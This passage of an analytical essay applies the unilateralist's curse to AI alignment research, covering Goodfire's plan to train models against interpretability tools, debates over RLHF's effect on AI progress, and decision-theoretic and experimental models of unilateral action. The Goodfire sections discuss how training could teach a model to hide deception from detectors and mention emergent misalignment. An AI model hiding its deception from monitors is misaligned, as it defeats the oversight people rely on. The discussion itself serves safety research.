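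The excuse fails altogether if everyone uses it. In the example, there is about a 50% chance that none of the other four groups would act on its own judgement, so a group that assumes one of them will start the project is wrong about half the time. If all five groups assume this and act on it, the project goes ahead every time, compared with 58% of the time if they follow their own estimates. Each group can then truthfully say that the others would have done it, but the others may have acted only because they made the same assumption.

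This also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Wu and Gerstenberg's *If not me, then who?* models people's judgements of responsibility using the probability that the outcome would have been different if someone else had been in the person's place. On that test alone, none of the five groups would be responsible for a harm they caused together.

Rotblat changed his mind about keeping silent when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on an atomic bomb. He confided in colleagues, and according to Bostrom et al., this started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

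### Institutions that catch mistakes

Even when a project meets all the conditions, other people may catch the mistake before it does much harm. Armstrong argues that this is the usual case. He imagines a researcher whose computer program finds a promising molecule against malaria but also flags possible side effects. Many rivals are doing similar searches, so the most optimistic of them will decide whether the molecule goes forward. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly put it forward, because drug development has many later stages designed to detect dangers. He also thinks society benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of those ideas probably are worthless.

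Armstrong makes three exceptions. The first is tail risks, small chances of extreme disaster, for which society is usually badly prepared. He gives the example of experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous. When critics objected, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, a process designed for ordinary research. The second is areas with too little regulation. Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to control pollution, so the designer of leaded petrol should have taken much more care. The third is new technologies, because governments seldom regulate them in advance. The danger is greatest when a large company can give a product to a great many people at once, since a popular product is hard to ban later.

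All three exceptions apply to future AI, though in 2016 Armstrong explicitly excluded the AI of the time. His malaria example still suggests an objection to applying the curse to alignment research. A new alignment method is more like the molecule than the finished drug, and developers can test a model that uses the method before they release it.

Such tests can catch a method that makes the model itself behave badly, but they are much less useful for detecting the side effects that alignment researchers disagree about. Testing one model will not reveal that a paper will let every company build dangerous systems sooner. And if a method has trained models to hide deception from an interpretability tool, a safety test that relies on that tool will miss the deception.

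## Two disputed projects: training on a model's internals, and learning from human feedback

Developers mostly use interpretability tools to inspect a model after training it. In February 2026, the company Goodfire announced that it would also use them during training to control what a model learns. Goodfire expects this to make AI safer, while critics fear it will ruin the tools as a way to check whether a model is safe. An older dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots using people's judgements. Researchers who feared an AI catastrophe helped develop it, and safety researchers still disagree about whether that was a mistake.

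### Goodfire's plan

Thomas McGrath, one of Goodfire's founders, set out the company's plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He describes current training as expensive guesswork. Developers choose the data, train the model, test it, change something and try again, without seeing what the model learns from any one example.

McGrath gives the example of a text that solves maths problems in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate all the time. Interpretability tools can link parts of the model to concepts that people recognise, so a developer could predict both changes and keep only the improvement in maths. Simply blocking the pirate concept fails because the model learns another way to represent it, but McGrath says other methods avoid this problem. He would eventually like a second AI system to decide what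 the model should learn from each example, following written principles.

This matters for safety because models also learn things nobody intended. McGrath cites research on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. Developers now try to prevent this by guessing what might go wrong and collecting enough varied data to counteract it.

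### Why critics object

A day after the essay appeared, Satya Benson asked in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* whether the company was managing the risks properly. Some safety researchers call training against an interpretability tool "the most forbidden technique", because a model may learn to hide its deception from the tool instead of learning to stop deceiving.

One person who answered Benson's question thought Goodfire might be doing something different, because it wants to choose among the lessons in the data instead of punishing whatever a detector finds. They also suggested that rewards linked to internal states can work well in principle, since human compassion seems to depend on a reward that responds to what we believe about a friend's feelings, even when the friend is far away, and compassion doesn't wear off with age. Someone else replied that choosing among lessons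 would help only if developers could identify and understand all of them. Otherwise the bad behaviour would move into the parts of the model that developers don't understand.

McGrath accepts that the fear is reasonable and that simple versions of the technique fail in this way, but he reports an experiment in which a more careful version did not. The model earned rewards based on the output of a hallucination detector, which read a copy of the model that training could not alter. After the model had trained on billions of tokens (word fragments), the detector could still recognise its hallucinations. This is encouraging, but a detector for deliberate deception, the use critics care most about, might fare worse.

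McGrath also proposes using one set of tools for training and another for testing. The training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, but developers can use slower, more thorough tools for a single inspection before release. This works only if the second set still works after training against the first. McGrath concedes that the most successful tools so far all depend on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how different the two sets can be. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them on the most advanced models.

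Goodfire has continued in this direction. On 11 February 2026 it published *Features as Rewards*, which is about reducing hallucinations. In April it published *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which is about finding and reducing unwanted behaviour that models acquire in the later stages of training.

### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended this kind of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He finds the alarm odd because the work is normal in the field. He has done some himself, as have researchers at FAR.AI and in Anthropic's fellowship programme. He doesn't know whether using the technique on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to do the research to find out.

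Several of Nanda's open questions bear on the critics' fear, including whether developers who train against one detector can build a new one afterwards, and whether the training also spoils very different tools. He expects some versions of the technique to be more dangerous than others. If developers keep rebuilding the detector during training, the model may end up in a state that no detector of that kind can read. He is much less worried about using the technique to improve a model's programming style, for example, because this puts little pressure on the model to hide anything.

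Nanda also questions how much would be lost by training on a model's internals. Critics want to keep interpretability as an independent test of finished models, but Nanda does not trust any existing lie detector and considers Anthropic's uses of interpretability in its safety reports experimental.

He suggested that opponents of the research must believe both that companies would make AI less safe by using the technique and that research would lead them to use it. He doubted that research would have this effect, because changing a large company's training systems would be "such a massive pain". A commenter under Nanda's post disagreed, estimating that the work would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that the simplest version, in which the detector's score counts towards the model's reward, would be only "fairly annoying" to set up.

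Another commenter thought companies should wait for evidence that a technique does not teach models to hide bad behaviour before adopting it. In this person's experience, companies adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it does. Nanda replied that such harm would be easy to demonstrate, and that he would probably ask a junior researcher to do it. But he thought companies would also need to see that the tool it damaged had been useful. If he is right, a company could adopt the technique before anyone has found out what a better version of the tool would have revealed.

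### Does the curse explain the Goodfire dispute?

Several groups were already doing this research, so it would have continued even if Goodfire had held back, although perhaps with less money and attention.

The number of groups doing this research doesn't show that it is good, because nobody knows how many others considered it and decided against it. In the earlier example, at least three of five independent groups would approve a good project worth +1 in 97% of cases, but a harmful one worth −1 in only 3%, so three active groups out of five would suggest a good project. If there were twenty groups, about seventeen would approve a good project and about three would approve a harmful one by mistake, so three active groups would be a sign that the project is harmful.

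The critics' worst case also requires a company that trains advanced models to adopt the method. A company that sees the danger can decline, but this is weak protection if each company decides for itself. Nanda counts about five leading developers that might use the method. If it is harmful and five companies judge it with the error rates used earlier, there is a 58% chance that at least one adopts it. That company would mainly damage the tests of its own models, but everyone would be at risk if those models later caused a catastrophe.

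Research can make companies more or less likely to train on a model's internals. A study showing that detectors fail after such training would give every company a reason to hold back, but one that wrongly reports success could mislead them all at once. The value of the research therefore depends on whether researchers look for failures as hard as they look for useful results.

Goodfire has a commercial reason to be optimistic. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire announced the new direction along with a $150 million funding round. One of Nanda's commenters suspected that Goodfire meant to sell the technique to leading AI companies, but Nanda thought those companies would develop it themselves rather than pay much for it. Nanda works for a different company, so money does not easily explain his own support. However, his judgement is not fully independent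 of Goodfire's, because he has worked on the same kind of research, and McGrath thanks him for comments on the essay and for earlier discussions.

The curse explains little about how this research began, because many people wanted to do it and they had compared their views. It would apply much better to a future case in which most leading companies decided against the technique and one used it anyway.

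### Christiano's defence of RLHF

In a typical version of RLHF, people compare several answers from a model and choose the best. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method suits tasks that are easier to judge than to define, such as being polite and helpful.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). He had not expected it to solve alignment, because people struggle to judge the consequences of an advanced system's actions, and a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. Christiano wanted to get a basic method working so that researchers could see how it failed and build better ones on it, such as debate, in which AI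 systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. He thought a field that avoided anything useful to companies would never learn to put its ideas into practice.

The main objection to RLHF research is that it made AI products more attractive and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replies that there were few safety researchers and they were not trying to speed up AI, so their contribution was probably small. He guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He estimates that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, which brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

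Christiano also doubts that a delay would have done much good. If companies are slow to realise what their models can do, they may invest more suddenly when they find out, making progress more abrupt. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. He compares avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones. He thinks most useful safety work will happen once researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so earlier years are worth less.

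Christiano made his strongest concession in the comments. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, but wrote that he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked at a smaller scale. He thought this was a better criticism than the claim that RLHF had greatly accelerated AI. He also thought there was a stronger case against safety researchers' part in training large language models than against their work on RLHF.

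### How much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT

OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months before Christiano's post. A commenter on the post cited an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT already had 100 million monthly users, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. If RLHF was responsible for this success, it is hard to believe that the method had only a small effect on the industry.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older model GPT-3. He compared the release to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good the underlying models had become. He believed supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples of good conversations, would have had a very similar effect.

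Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first appeared. Habryka estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was happy to accept that ChatGPT might have added 2–5% to it. Christiano estimated that this brought advanced AI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. These estimates cover the whole release, and Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks. He worried even more that Microsoft and Google were now racing each other, because he considered them less careful than the existing leaders.

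The evidence does not settle how much RLHF contributed. OpenAI had released two similar versions of GPT-3.5, one trained with supervised learning and a later one with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later version was only modestly better. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data, so the comparison does not isolate RLHF. Ordinary tests also reveal little about how well a chatbot resists attempts to make it misbehave, which matters a great deal to a company that wants to sell one.

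Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known to users as Sydney, seemed to be a better test in early 2023. Its behaviour was so erratic that Habryka called it "economically unviable". He took this as evidence that supervised learning was not an adequate substitute for RLHF, but he was relying on another forum member's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, made a third comparison in *What just happened?* (August 2026). One version of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that used RLHF, had 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI reported that its human judges preferred this version's answers to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters. Ngo adds that the larger model had been through supervised learning. If so, RLHF improved the answers more, in those judges' view, than a hundredfold increase in size did, and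 Christiano was wrong to think that supervised learning would have done nearly as well.

The argument depends on that detail, because if the larger model had not learned from examples of good answers, the comparison would show only that some kind of training on human judgements helps a great deal. The researcher Beth Barnes also objected that InstructGPT had probably learned the tastes of the particular people who judged it. Ngo at first thought this made little difference, but later accepted that it could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. He still finds it suspicious that Christiano published a striking result in favour of RLHF but did not mention it when assessing the method's impact.

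### Ngo's history

Ngo is not confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, because he thinks nobody can reliably estimate effects on that scale. He complains that safety researchers set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities and then did much of the work that made AI more capable.

Ngo's account covers three companies. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led the effort to build larger language models, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed stronger models to study. Others there worked on WebGPT, a system that could browse the internet, because they hoped that looking things up would make models more honest. ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind, persuaded the company to take language models seriously, and then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that used RLHF.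 Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant as a way to study alignment, but Ngo objects that the company was creating the very thing it proposed to align.

Ngo thinks motivated reasoning explains this pattern better than honest mistakes do. A researcher can always imagine some future in which their work helps, and a job at a leading company brings money, prestige and influence, so people tend to find arguments for what they already wanted to do. Ngo includes himself, since prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

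Ngo gives the overhang argument as an example. Safety researchers used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would keep AI from advancing too quickly. If people speed up every input, nothing will be left to slow progress later. One commenter on Ngo's post replied that this misreads the argument. AI may reach a dangerous level earlier, but with fewer chips available it will then pass through that level more slowly, giving people longer to respond when it matters most. Whether that extra time is worth the years lost beforehand depends on how useful early preparation is, so an honest person could defend either view.

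Other facts count against Ngo's explanation, or at least show how hard it is to confirm. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to do theoretical research at a much smaller organisation, which is surprising if prestige had shaped his reasoning. Ngo answers that a job at a leading company offers less and less after the first few years. Ngo had also cited Amodei as someone unwilling to hold back even a paper that directly accelerated AI, inferring Amodei's motives from the fact that his team published it. Ngo withdrew the claim after commenters told him that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed releasing it.

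One commenter showed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for decades and did not work for any of these companies, had praised OpenAI's follow-up paper on summarising text with RLHF. Another clarified that Yudkowsky liked it mainly because the researchers had measured how the method breaks down when a model is optimised too strongly for its judges' approval. Ngo said the praise still moved him somewhat towards the view that RLHF was a reasonable bet at the time and only looks bad in hindsight.

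Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise AI systems that are hard for people to check, found part of Ngo's case persuasive. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so he ought to change his own career if those choices made things worse. But he wanted the benefits counted too. He argued that current models could cause far more damage than they do, and that they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which lets people monitor them. Ngo replied that much of this was luck, and that no one could reliably work out what would have happened without the safety research.

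Another commenter thought that deep disagreement about the future explains more than self-deception does. Someone who expects AI systems to do most alignment research will not mind if work today advances capabilities more than safety, because those systems could make up the difference later. Someone who expects such systems to be untrustworthy will see the same work as reckless. They can disagree in this way without either being biased, even though one of them must be wrong.

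### One optimist or a shared mistake

If RLHF did more harm than good, the curse would explain this well only if most informed researchers had judged it harmful and a few optimists had gone ahead. Habryka had been arguing against it for two years, but safety researchers at three leading companies worked on it, and Marks and Yudkowsky were not obvious opponents. The method also developed over several years and many papers, so no single decision by one group settled the matter.

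The three companies' judgements were not independent, because Irving took his experience from OpenAI to DeepMind and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. When Christiano said that others would have developed RLHF anyway, Habryka replied that the only other laboratory he could think of with a similar system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Ngo makes the same objection to researchers who justified their work by saying that someone else would do it, when that person was often another safety researcher with the same excuse.

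Shared optimism has different consequences from the curse. Suppose a harmful project has a value of −1, and career incentives raise all five people's estimates of that value by the same amount, while their other errors remain independent. The table shows how often the project goes ahead under three ways of deciding.

| Amount added to every estimate | One person decides | Majority of five decides | Any of the five can act |
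|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 3% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 17% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 97% |

When incentives add 1 to every estimate, a majority approves the harmful project half the time, and consulting colleagues is no better than asking one person. If Ngo's history is right, the real situation was close to the bottom row, so researchers at the three companies could all have consulted one another and still developed RLHF.

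Some events around RLHF do resemble the curse. Ngo credits Anthropic with holding back its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out. One commenter recalled Amodei saying in an interview that a version was already usable, and had heard that the company feared accelerating a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and Anthropic's restraint could no longer prevent the race. Even Christiano, who defends RLHF research, said it was reasonable to think the release was "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". One company was enough to produce the effect, and nobody could undo it. But OpenAI also stood to gain from being first, so competition may have influenced its decision more than a mistaken estimate of what was good for the world.

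Ideas that people kept to themselves provide better evidence of the curse. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, recalls that his group spent part of a retreat in early 2023 discussing how to make language models more capable, for example by giving them space to write notes as they worked. The group judged that publishing would accelerate AI, so it wrote nothing. Ngo reports that more than a year before it became common to have models write out their reasoning step by step, a researcher known as Janus noticed that this improved their performance but did not publicise it. The techniques spread anyway once other people published them. Another commenter pressed a research collective not to publicise step-by-step reasoning and now doubts that this made any difference.

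Kulveit adds that his group received almost no credit for its silence and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A group that had published the same ideas would probably have grown and become better known. Incentives can therefore make the curse worse even if they never distort anyone's reasoning. Influence shifts from people who hold back to people who go ahead, so after some years the researchers with the most power to start new projects are disproportionately those who thought well of the earlier ones.

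## Whether a researcher can correct for the curse alone

Kulveit's group and Janus both kept quiet about ideas that other people later published. Anyone about to publish such an idea might be the only person who thinks well of it, after several others have considered and rejected it. Those rejections leave no trace, but a researcher can allow for them by demanding stronger reasons before going ahead. In theory, researchers who all do this can remove much of the curse without speaking to one another, but in experiments people usually adjust too little.

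### Raising the bar

Bidders have a similar remedy for the winner's curse, called bid shading. Suppose an oil company estimates that a lease is worth $10 million. If it outbids nine rivals, its estimate was probably the highest of the ten, and therefore probably too high. A rational company works out what the lease is worth on average when it wins, perhaps $8 million, and bases its bid on that figure.

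Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to unilateralist situations. In their model, a researcher's decision to publish a method matters only if everyone else holds back, because otherwise someone else will publish it anyway. If everyone else does hold back, they have presumably all judged the method harmful, which is evidence against it. The researcher should therefore evaluate the project as if all the others had declined it, and go ahead only if it still looks good. In the veto version of the curse, a person who can block a project should instead suppose that everyone else approves of it, and block it only if it still looks harmful.

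Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires in a simple case. The true values of projects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so good and harmful projects are equally common. The agents' errors follow the same distribution. All the agents use the same threshold and start a project only if their estimate of its value is above it. The best threshold for the group is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five agents and 1.5 for ten.

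At the best threshold, an agent whose estimate only just reaches T should expect the project to be worth nothing in the decisive case:

E(V* | own estimate = T, all other estimates below T) = 0

One of two agents estimates a project's value at 0.54. Because the errors in estimates vary as much as the projects' true values, the agent should expect the project to be worth only half the estimate, or 0.27, even when deciding alone. If the agent also supposes that the other agent's estimate is below 0.54, the expected value falls to zero.

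The next table shows what happens if the five groups from earlier all use the same threshold. Each group can start a harmful project worth −1 or a good one worth +1.

| Threshold used by all five groups | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive agents) | 58% | 0.01% |
| 0.54 (best for two agents) | 27% | 0.4% |
| 1.13 (best for five agents) | 8% | 5% |
| 1.5 (best for ten agents) | 3% | 16% |

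The groups don't need to know exactly how many of them there are. If all five wrongly believe that only two groups could act, they still cut the risk by more than half. If they believe there are ten, they become too cautious and miss about one good project in six.

In *Unilateralist*, a message to an online mailing list, Sandberg (2012) compares the threshold with other ways of deciding. On the assumptions above, five naive agents lose 47% of the value they would obtain if they always knew a project's true value. One agent deciding for everyone loses 29%. If all five use the best threshold, they lose 17%. A majority vote reduces the loss to 12%, and averaging all five estimates reduces it to 9%. Sandberg gives the same order but describes larger gains, with losses roughly halving at each of the first three steps. Either way, agents who cannot communicate can use the threshold to do better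 than a single decision-maker and get most of the benefit of a vote.

These results hold only if every agent knows how project values and errors vary, that the errors are independent, and that the others are using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the necessary calculation, because human minds have limited computing power and the value of a real project is seldom a single number that people can compare.

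The threshold's benefit depends on everyone using it, which matters most for a researcher acting alone. If one of the five groups adopts 1.13 and the other four remain naive, the harmful project still goes ahead 51% of the time. Even if four groups adopt it, a single naive group raises the risk from 8% to 21%. A researcher can therefore avoid starting a harmful project, but can do little to stop someone else from starting it.

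However, such a researcher loses very little by being cautious. Four naive groups will almost never all overlook a good project, so if none of them acts, the project is probably bad, and the fifth can hold back with little risk that a good project goes undone. A group that knows the other four are naive should use a threshold of about 3.3, which its estimates would exceed only about 1% of the time.

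A researcher needs less caution when groups share errors. In the earlier case of two camps whose members make identical errors, five groups supply only two independent estimates. The best threshold is then 0.54 instead of 1.13, because a researcher learns no more from the silence of several groups in the other camp than from the silence of one.

### If everyone reasons this way

The case in which a researcher's choice is decisive depends on what the other researchers would do, and they may be reasoning about that case too. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) analysed this problem for juries in *Convicting the Innocent*. If all twelve jurors must vote guilty to convict, one juror's vote matters only when the other eleven have voted guilty, which suggests that all eleven saw evidence of guilt. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may therefore vote guilty. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show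 that a unanimity rule can lead to frequent wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies their analysis to the unilateralist's curse. A researcher who can publish a paper is like a juror who can prevent a conviction, because either can settle the outcome alone. The post's example, from Bostrom and colleagues, concerns scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Publishing could help people develop defences, but could also help someone make a weapon.

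Each researcher must decide whether to publish a paper without knowing what the others will do. The paper is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each researcher has a private impression, or signal, of which it is. If signals are 75% accurate, a researcher has a 75% chance of a favourable impression when the paper is good and a 25% chance when it is harmful. The signals are independent given whether the paper is good or harmful, and all the researchers want the same outcome.

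Suppose there are 15 researchers, and each plans to publish if their own signal is favourable. One of them has a favourable signal and considers the case in which their choice decides whether the paper is published. In that case, the other 14 must all have had unfavourable signals, or one of them would have published. Each signal changes the odds by a factor of three, and the researcher's own favourable signal cancels one of the unfavourable ones. The remaining 13 put the odds against the paper at 3^13 to 1, or about 1.6 million to 1, so the researcher should stay silent.

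The plan is therefore not an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In general, with n researchers and signals of accuracy p, the probability that the paper is good in the decisive case is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

If researchers start at even odds on whether a paper helps or harms, and each gets an independent, equally accurate signal, then a paper that only one of them gets a favorable signal about has a below 50% chance of helping whenever there are at least three researchers. With five researchers and 75% accurate signals, the odds are 27 to 1 that the paper harms.

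A plan for everyone to always stay silent also fails. If the others would stay silent whatever they thought, a researcher learns nothing about the paper from their silence. A researcher with a favourable signal is then 75% confident again and should publish. But the others can reason the same way and will also publish on a favourable signal, so their silence becomes informative again.

The solution is a mixed strategy, in which researchers decide partly at random. Those with an unfavourable signal always stay silent, while those with a favourable signal publish only some of the time. Silence is then weak evidence against the paper, because some of the silent researchers may have had favourable signals. In equilibrium, the others' silence exactly cancels a researcher's own favourable signal, leaving them indifferent between publishing and staying silent. With 15 researchers, this happens when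 each publishes on a favourable signal about 15% of the time.

| How 15 researchers decide | Harmful paper is published | Good paper is missed |
|---|---|---|
| Each publishes on a favourable signal | 99% | less than 0.01% |
| Each publishes on about 15% of favourable signals | 43% | 18% |
| One researcher decides for everyone | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

As a group of rational researchers grows, each becomes less likely to publish, and the chance that anyone publishes a harmful paper levels off at about 42% rather than approaching certainty. In this respect, the usual account of the curse is too pessimistic about rational people.

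But if good and harmful papers are equally common, these 15 researchers still make the wrong decision 30% of the time, compared with 25% for one researcher deciding for everyone. In the threshold model, by contrast, a group that cannot communicate does better than one person. Estimates in that model vary in strength, so a high threshold leaves the decision to the agents with the strongest evidence in favour. In the voting game, all favourable signals are equally strong, so the researchers can hold back only at random. Real researchers are probably closer to the threshold model, since some have much better reasons than others for favouring a project.

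If a harmful paper would do more damage than a good one would do good, researchers may also want to be more than 50% sure that a paper is good before publishing it. If they want to be 70% sure, the chance that one of the 15 publishes a harmful paper falls to 12%, but they miss 67% of good papers. A stricter standard can't make up for the information they would gain by talking.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows how much the ban on talking matters. If jurors can communicate before they vote, or if a divided jury leads to a mistrial, there are general conditions under which each juror can simply vote according to the evidence, and unanimity makes fewer mistakes than any other voting rule. Researchers cannot redo the decision to publish once a paper is out, so only the first change, communication, applies to them.

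### When researchers start from different beliefs

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann appears to make disagreement impossible among rational people. It applies to agents who update their beliefs according to the laws of probability and who started with the same priors, the beliefs they held before seeing any evidence. If their current beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on, those beliefs must be the same.

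For example, two researchers might both start out 50% confident that a project is good, then each get a signal that is 75% accurate. One gets a favourable signal and becomes 75% confident, while the other gets an unfavourable signal and becomes 25% confident. If they honestly tell each other these figures, each can work out the other's signal without an explanation of the evidence. The signals cancel, so both return to 50%.

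If researchers always reached the same estimate, none of them would be an optimistic outlier and there would be no curse. Bostrom and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this happens in practice. Making everyone's honest estimate common knowledge is hard for the same reasons that sharing data is hard, and people seldom have identical priors.

Priors are a particular problem for alignment research because a researcher's threat model affects their opinion of a project before they see any evidence about it. Suppose one of five groups starts 90% confident that a project is good, and the other four start at 10%. Each group receives a signal that is 75% accurate. The optimistic group's signal is favourable, which raises its confidence to 96%. The other four decline the project.

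The other groups would have declined the project whatever their evidence, since a favourable signal would have raised their confidence only from 10% to 25%. The optimistic group therefore learns nothing from their refusals about the signals they received. It can follow the rules of probability exactly, remain 96% confident, and start the project. If it instead took each refusal as a sign of unfavourable evidence, its confidence would fall to 25%, and it should then hold back.

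Better evidence reduces this problem. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that different priors don't fully restore the curse, especially when signals are accurate. If signals were 95% accurate, a favourable one would raise a sceptical group's confidence from 10% to 68%, and the group would go ahead. The optimistic group can therefore infer from the four sceptical groups' refusals that they all had unfavourable signals, and its own confidence should fall to about 0.1%. Alignment researchers rarely have evidence this good about whether a project helps or harms. Karnofsky estimates that even a well-designed safety project is only slightly more likely than not to do good.

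A researcher should hesitate before dismissing all disagreement as a difference in threat models. People form threat models from arguments and past evidence, so one that most capable colleagues reject may be mistaken. The optimistic group can ignore its colleagues' refusals only if it has some reason, beyond having started with its own threat model, to think that model is better than theirs.

Agreement can also be weaker evidence than it looks. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), a mathematical survey of how people learn from one another, gives the example of a large population in which the first hundred people form a "Senate", combine their private information as well as possible, and announce a decision. Everyone else sees that decision and has one private signal of their own. If no private signal can outweigh the Senate's decision, everyone follows it, and the chance that they are all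 wrong equals the chance that the Senate is wrong, however large the population.

This might happen in a research field if most people take their view of a project from a few prominent researchers. Someone who hears that 500 colleagues have declined the project would then learn little more than what those few researchers think. The survey also shows that the problem disappears when private signals can be arbitrarily strong, because some people will then have enough evidence to break with the majority.

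### Experiments on unilateral decisions

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people correct for the curse. Their working paper, *It Only Takes One*, reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. In some experiments, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges read about a situation and said what they would do. In others, members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could bring about an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

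Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often went ahead when their own information made the option seem only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more, which is roughly how a naive agent behaves. But people also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes declined options that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, and people went ahead too often.

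One of the games shows how far they were from the best strategy. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation from July 2025, reproduces the fifth experiment. One of two boxes, A or B, contains a prize for the group. If any member chooses B, the group must open B. Otherwise it opens A. Each member privately receives a hint about which box has the prize and the probability, from 51% to 100%, that the hint is correct. Members decide how reliable a hint for B must be before they act on it.

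Baldava fitted a formula to the participants' choices. For a group of three, it gives an average requirement of about 76%, very close to the optimal 75%. For a group of 40, the optimal requirement rises by about 21 percentage points to 96%, but the formula's average rises by only about one point, to 77%.

If all 40 members act on hints that are at least 77% reliable, the group wrongly opens box B about 90% of the time when the prize is in A. If they require just over 96% reliability, the group makes this mistake about 5% of the time.

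The curse is worse when people differ in how reliable a hint must be before they act on it. In Baldava's formula, this requirement has a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points across individuals, so about four people in a group of 40 would act on a hint that was 60% reliable or less. Teaching the average person to be more careful would not remove the curse if a few people ignored the lesson.

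Raising the prize from one cent to one dollar modestly increased the average requirement, by 4.4 points in Baldava's formula. The best strategy in this game is the same for both prizes, so the participants were responding to something other than the probabilities, likely their dislike of responsibility. Lewis and colleagues report that this dislike reduced excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

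Disliking responsibility helps in small groups, but it is an unreliable substitute for the correction because it depends on how much blame people expect rather than on what other people's refusals reveal. In a large field, someone may feel less responsible because another person would probably have acted anyway, even though a larger number of refusals is stronger evidence of harm. The fear of blame can also stop good projects.

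According to Baldava, one of the main measures Lewis and colleagues suggest is to limit the number of people who can act, which doesn't require anyone to reason better. If the requirement is 77%, reducing the group from 40 to three would cut the chance of wrongly opening box B from about 90% to about 16%. But a researcher cannot impose such a limit alone.

These findings are more relevant to alignment than most laboratory studies of groups because some of the participants were AI researchers. But the researchers read about hypothetical cases, and they may act differently with a project they have spent a year on. By then they have probably grown attached to it, and they would lose the credit for it by holding back. The task with the boxes also has no equivalent of a threat model. Participants knew exactly how reliable their hints were and how many people were in the group, and most still adjusted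 too little.

### Auctions and juries

Studies of auctions suggest why people find the correction difficult. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reviews experiments in which people fail to infer what others know from how they behave. The winner's curse persists in the laboratory even with high stakes, public information, and moderately experienced bidders. It fades only among extremely experienced bidders.

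The takeover game isolates the mistake. A buyer makes a single offer for a company whose value only the seller knows, and the company is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller. Suppose its value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The seller accepts an offer of $60 only if the company is worth less than that to them. In those cases it is worth $30 to the seller on average and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15. Any positive offer loses money on average for the same reason. A buyer who overlooks this might reason that the company is worth $50 to the seller on average, and so $75 to the buyer, and conclude that offering $60 is profitable. Participants in experiments bid far too much.

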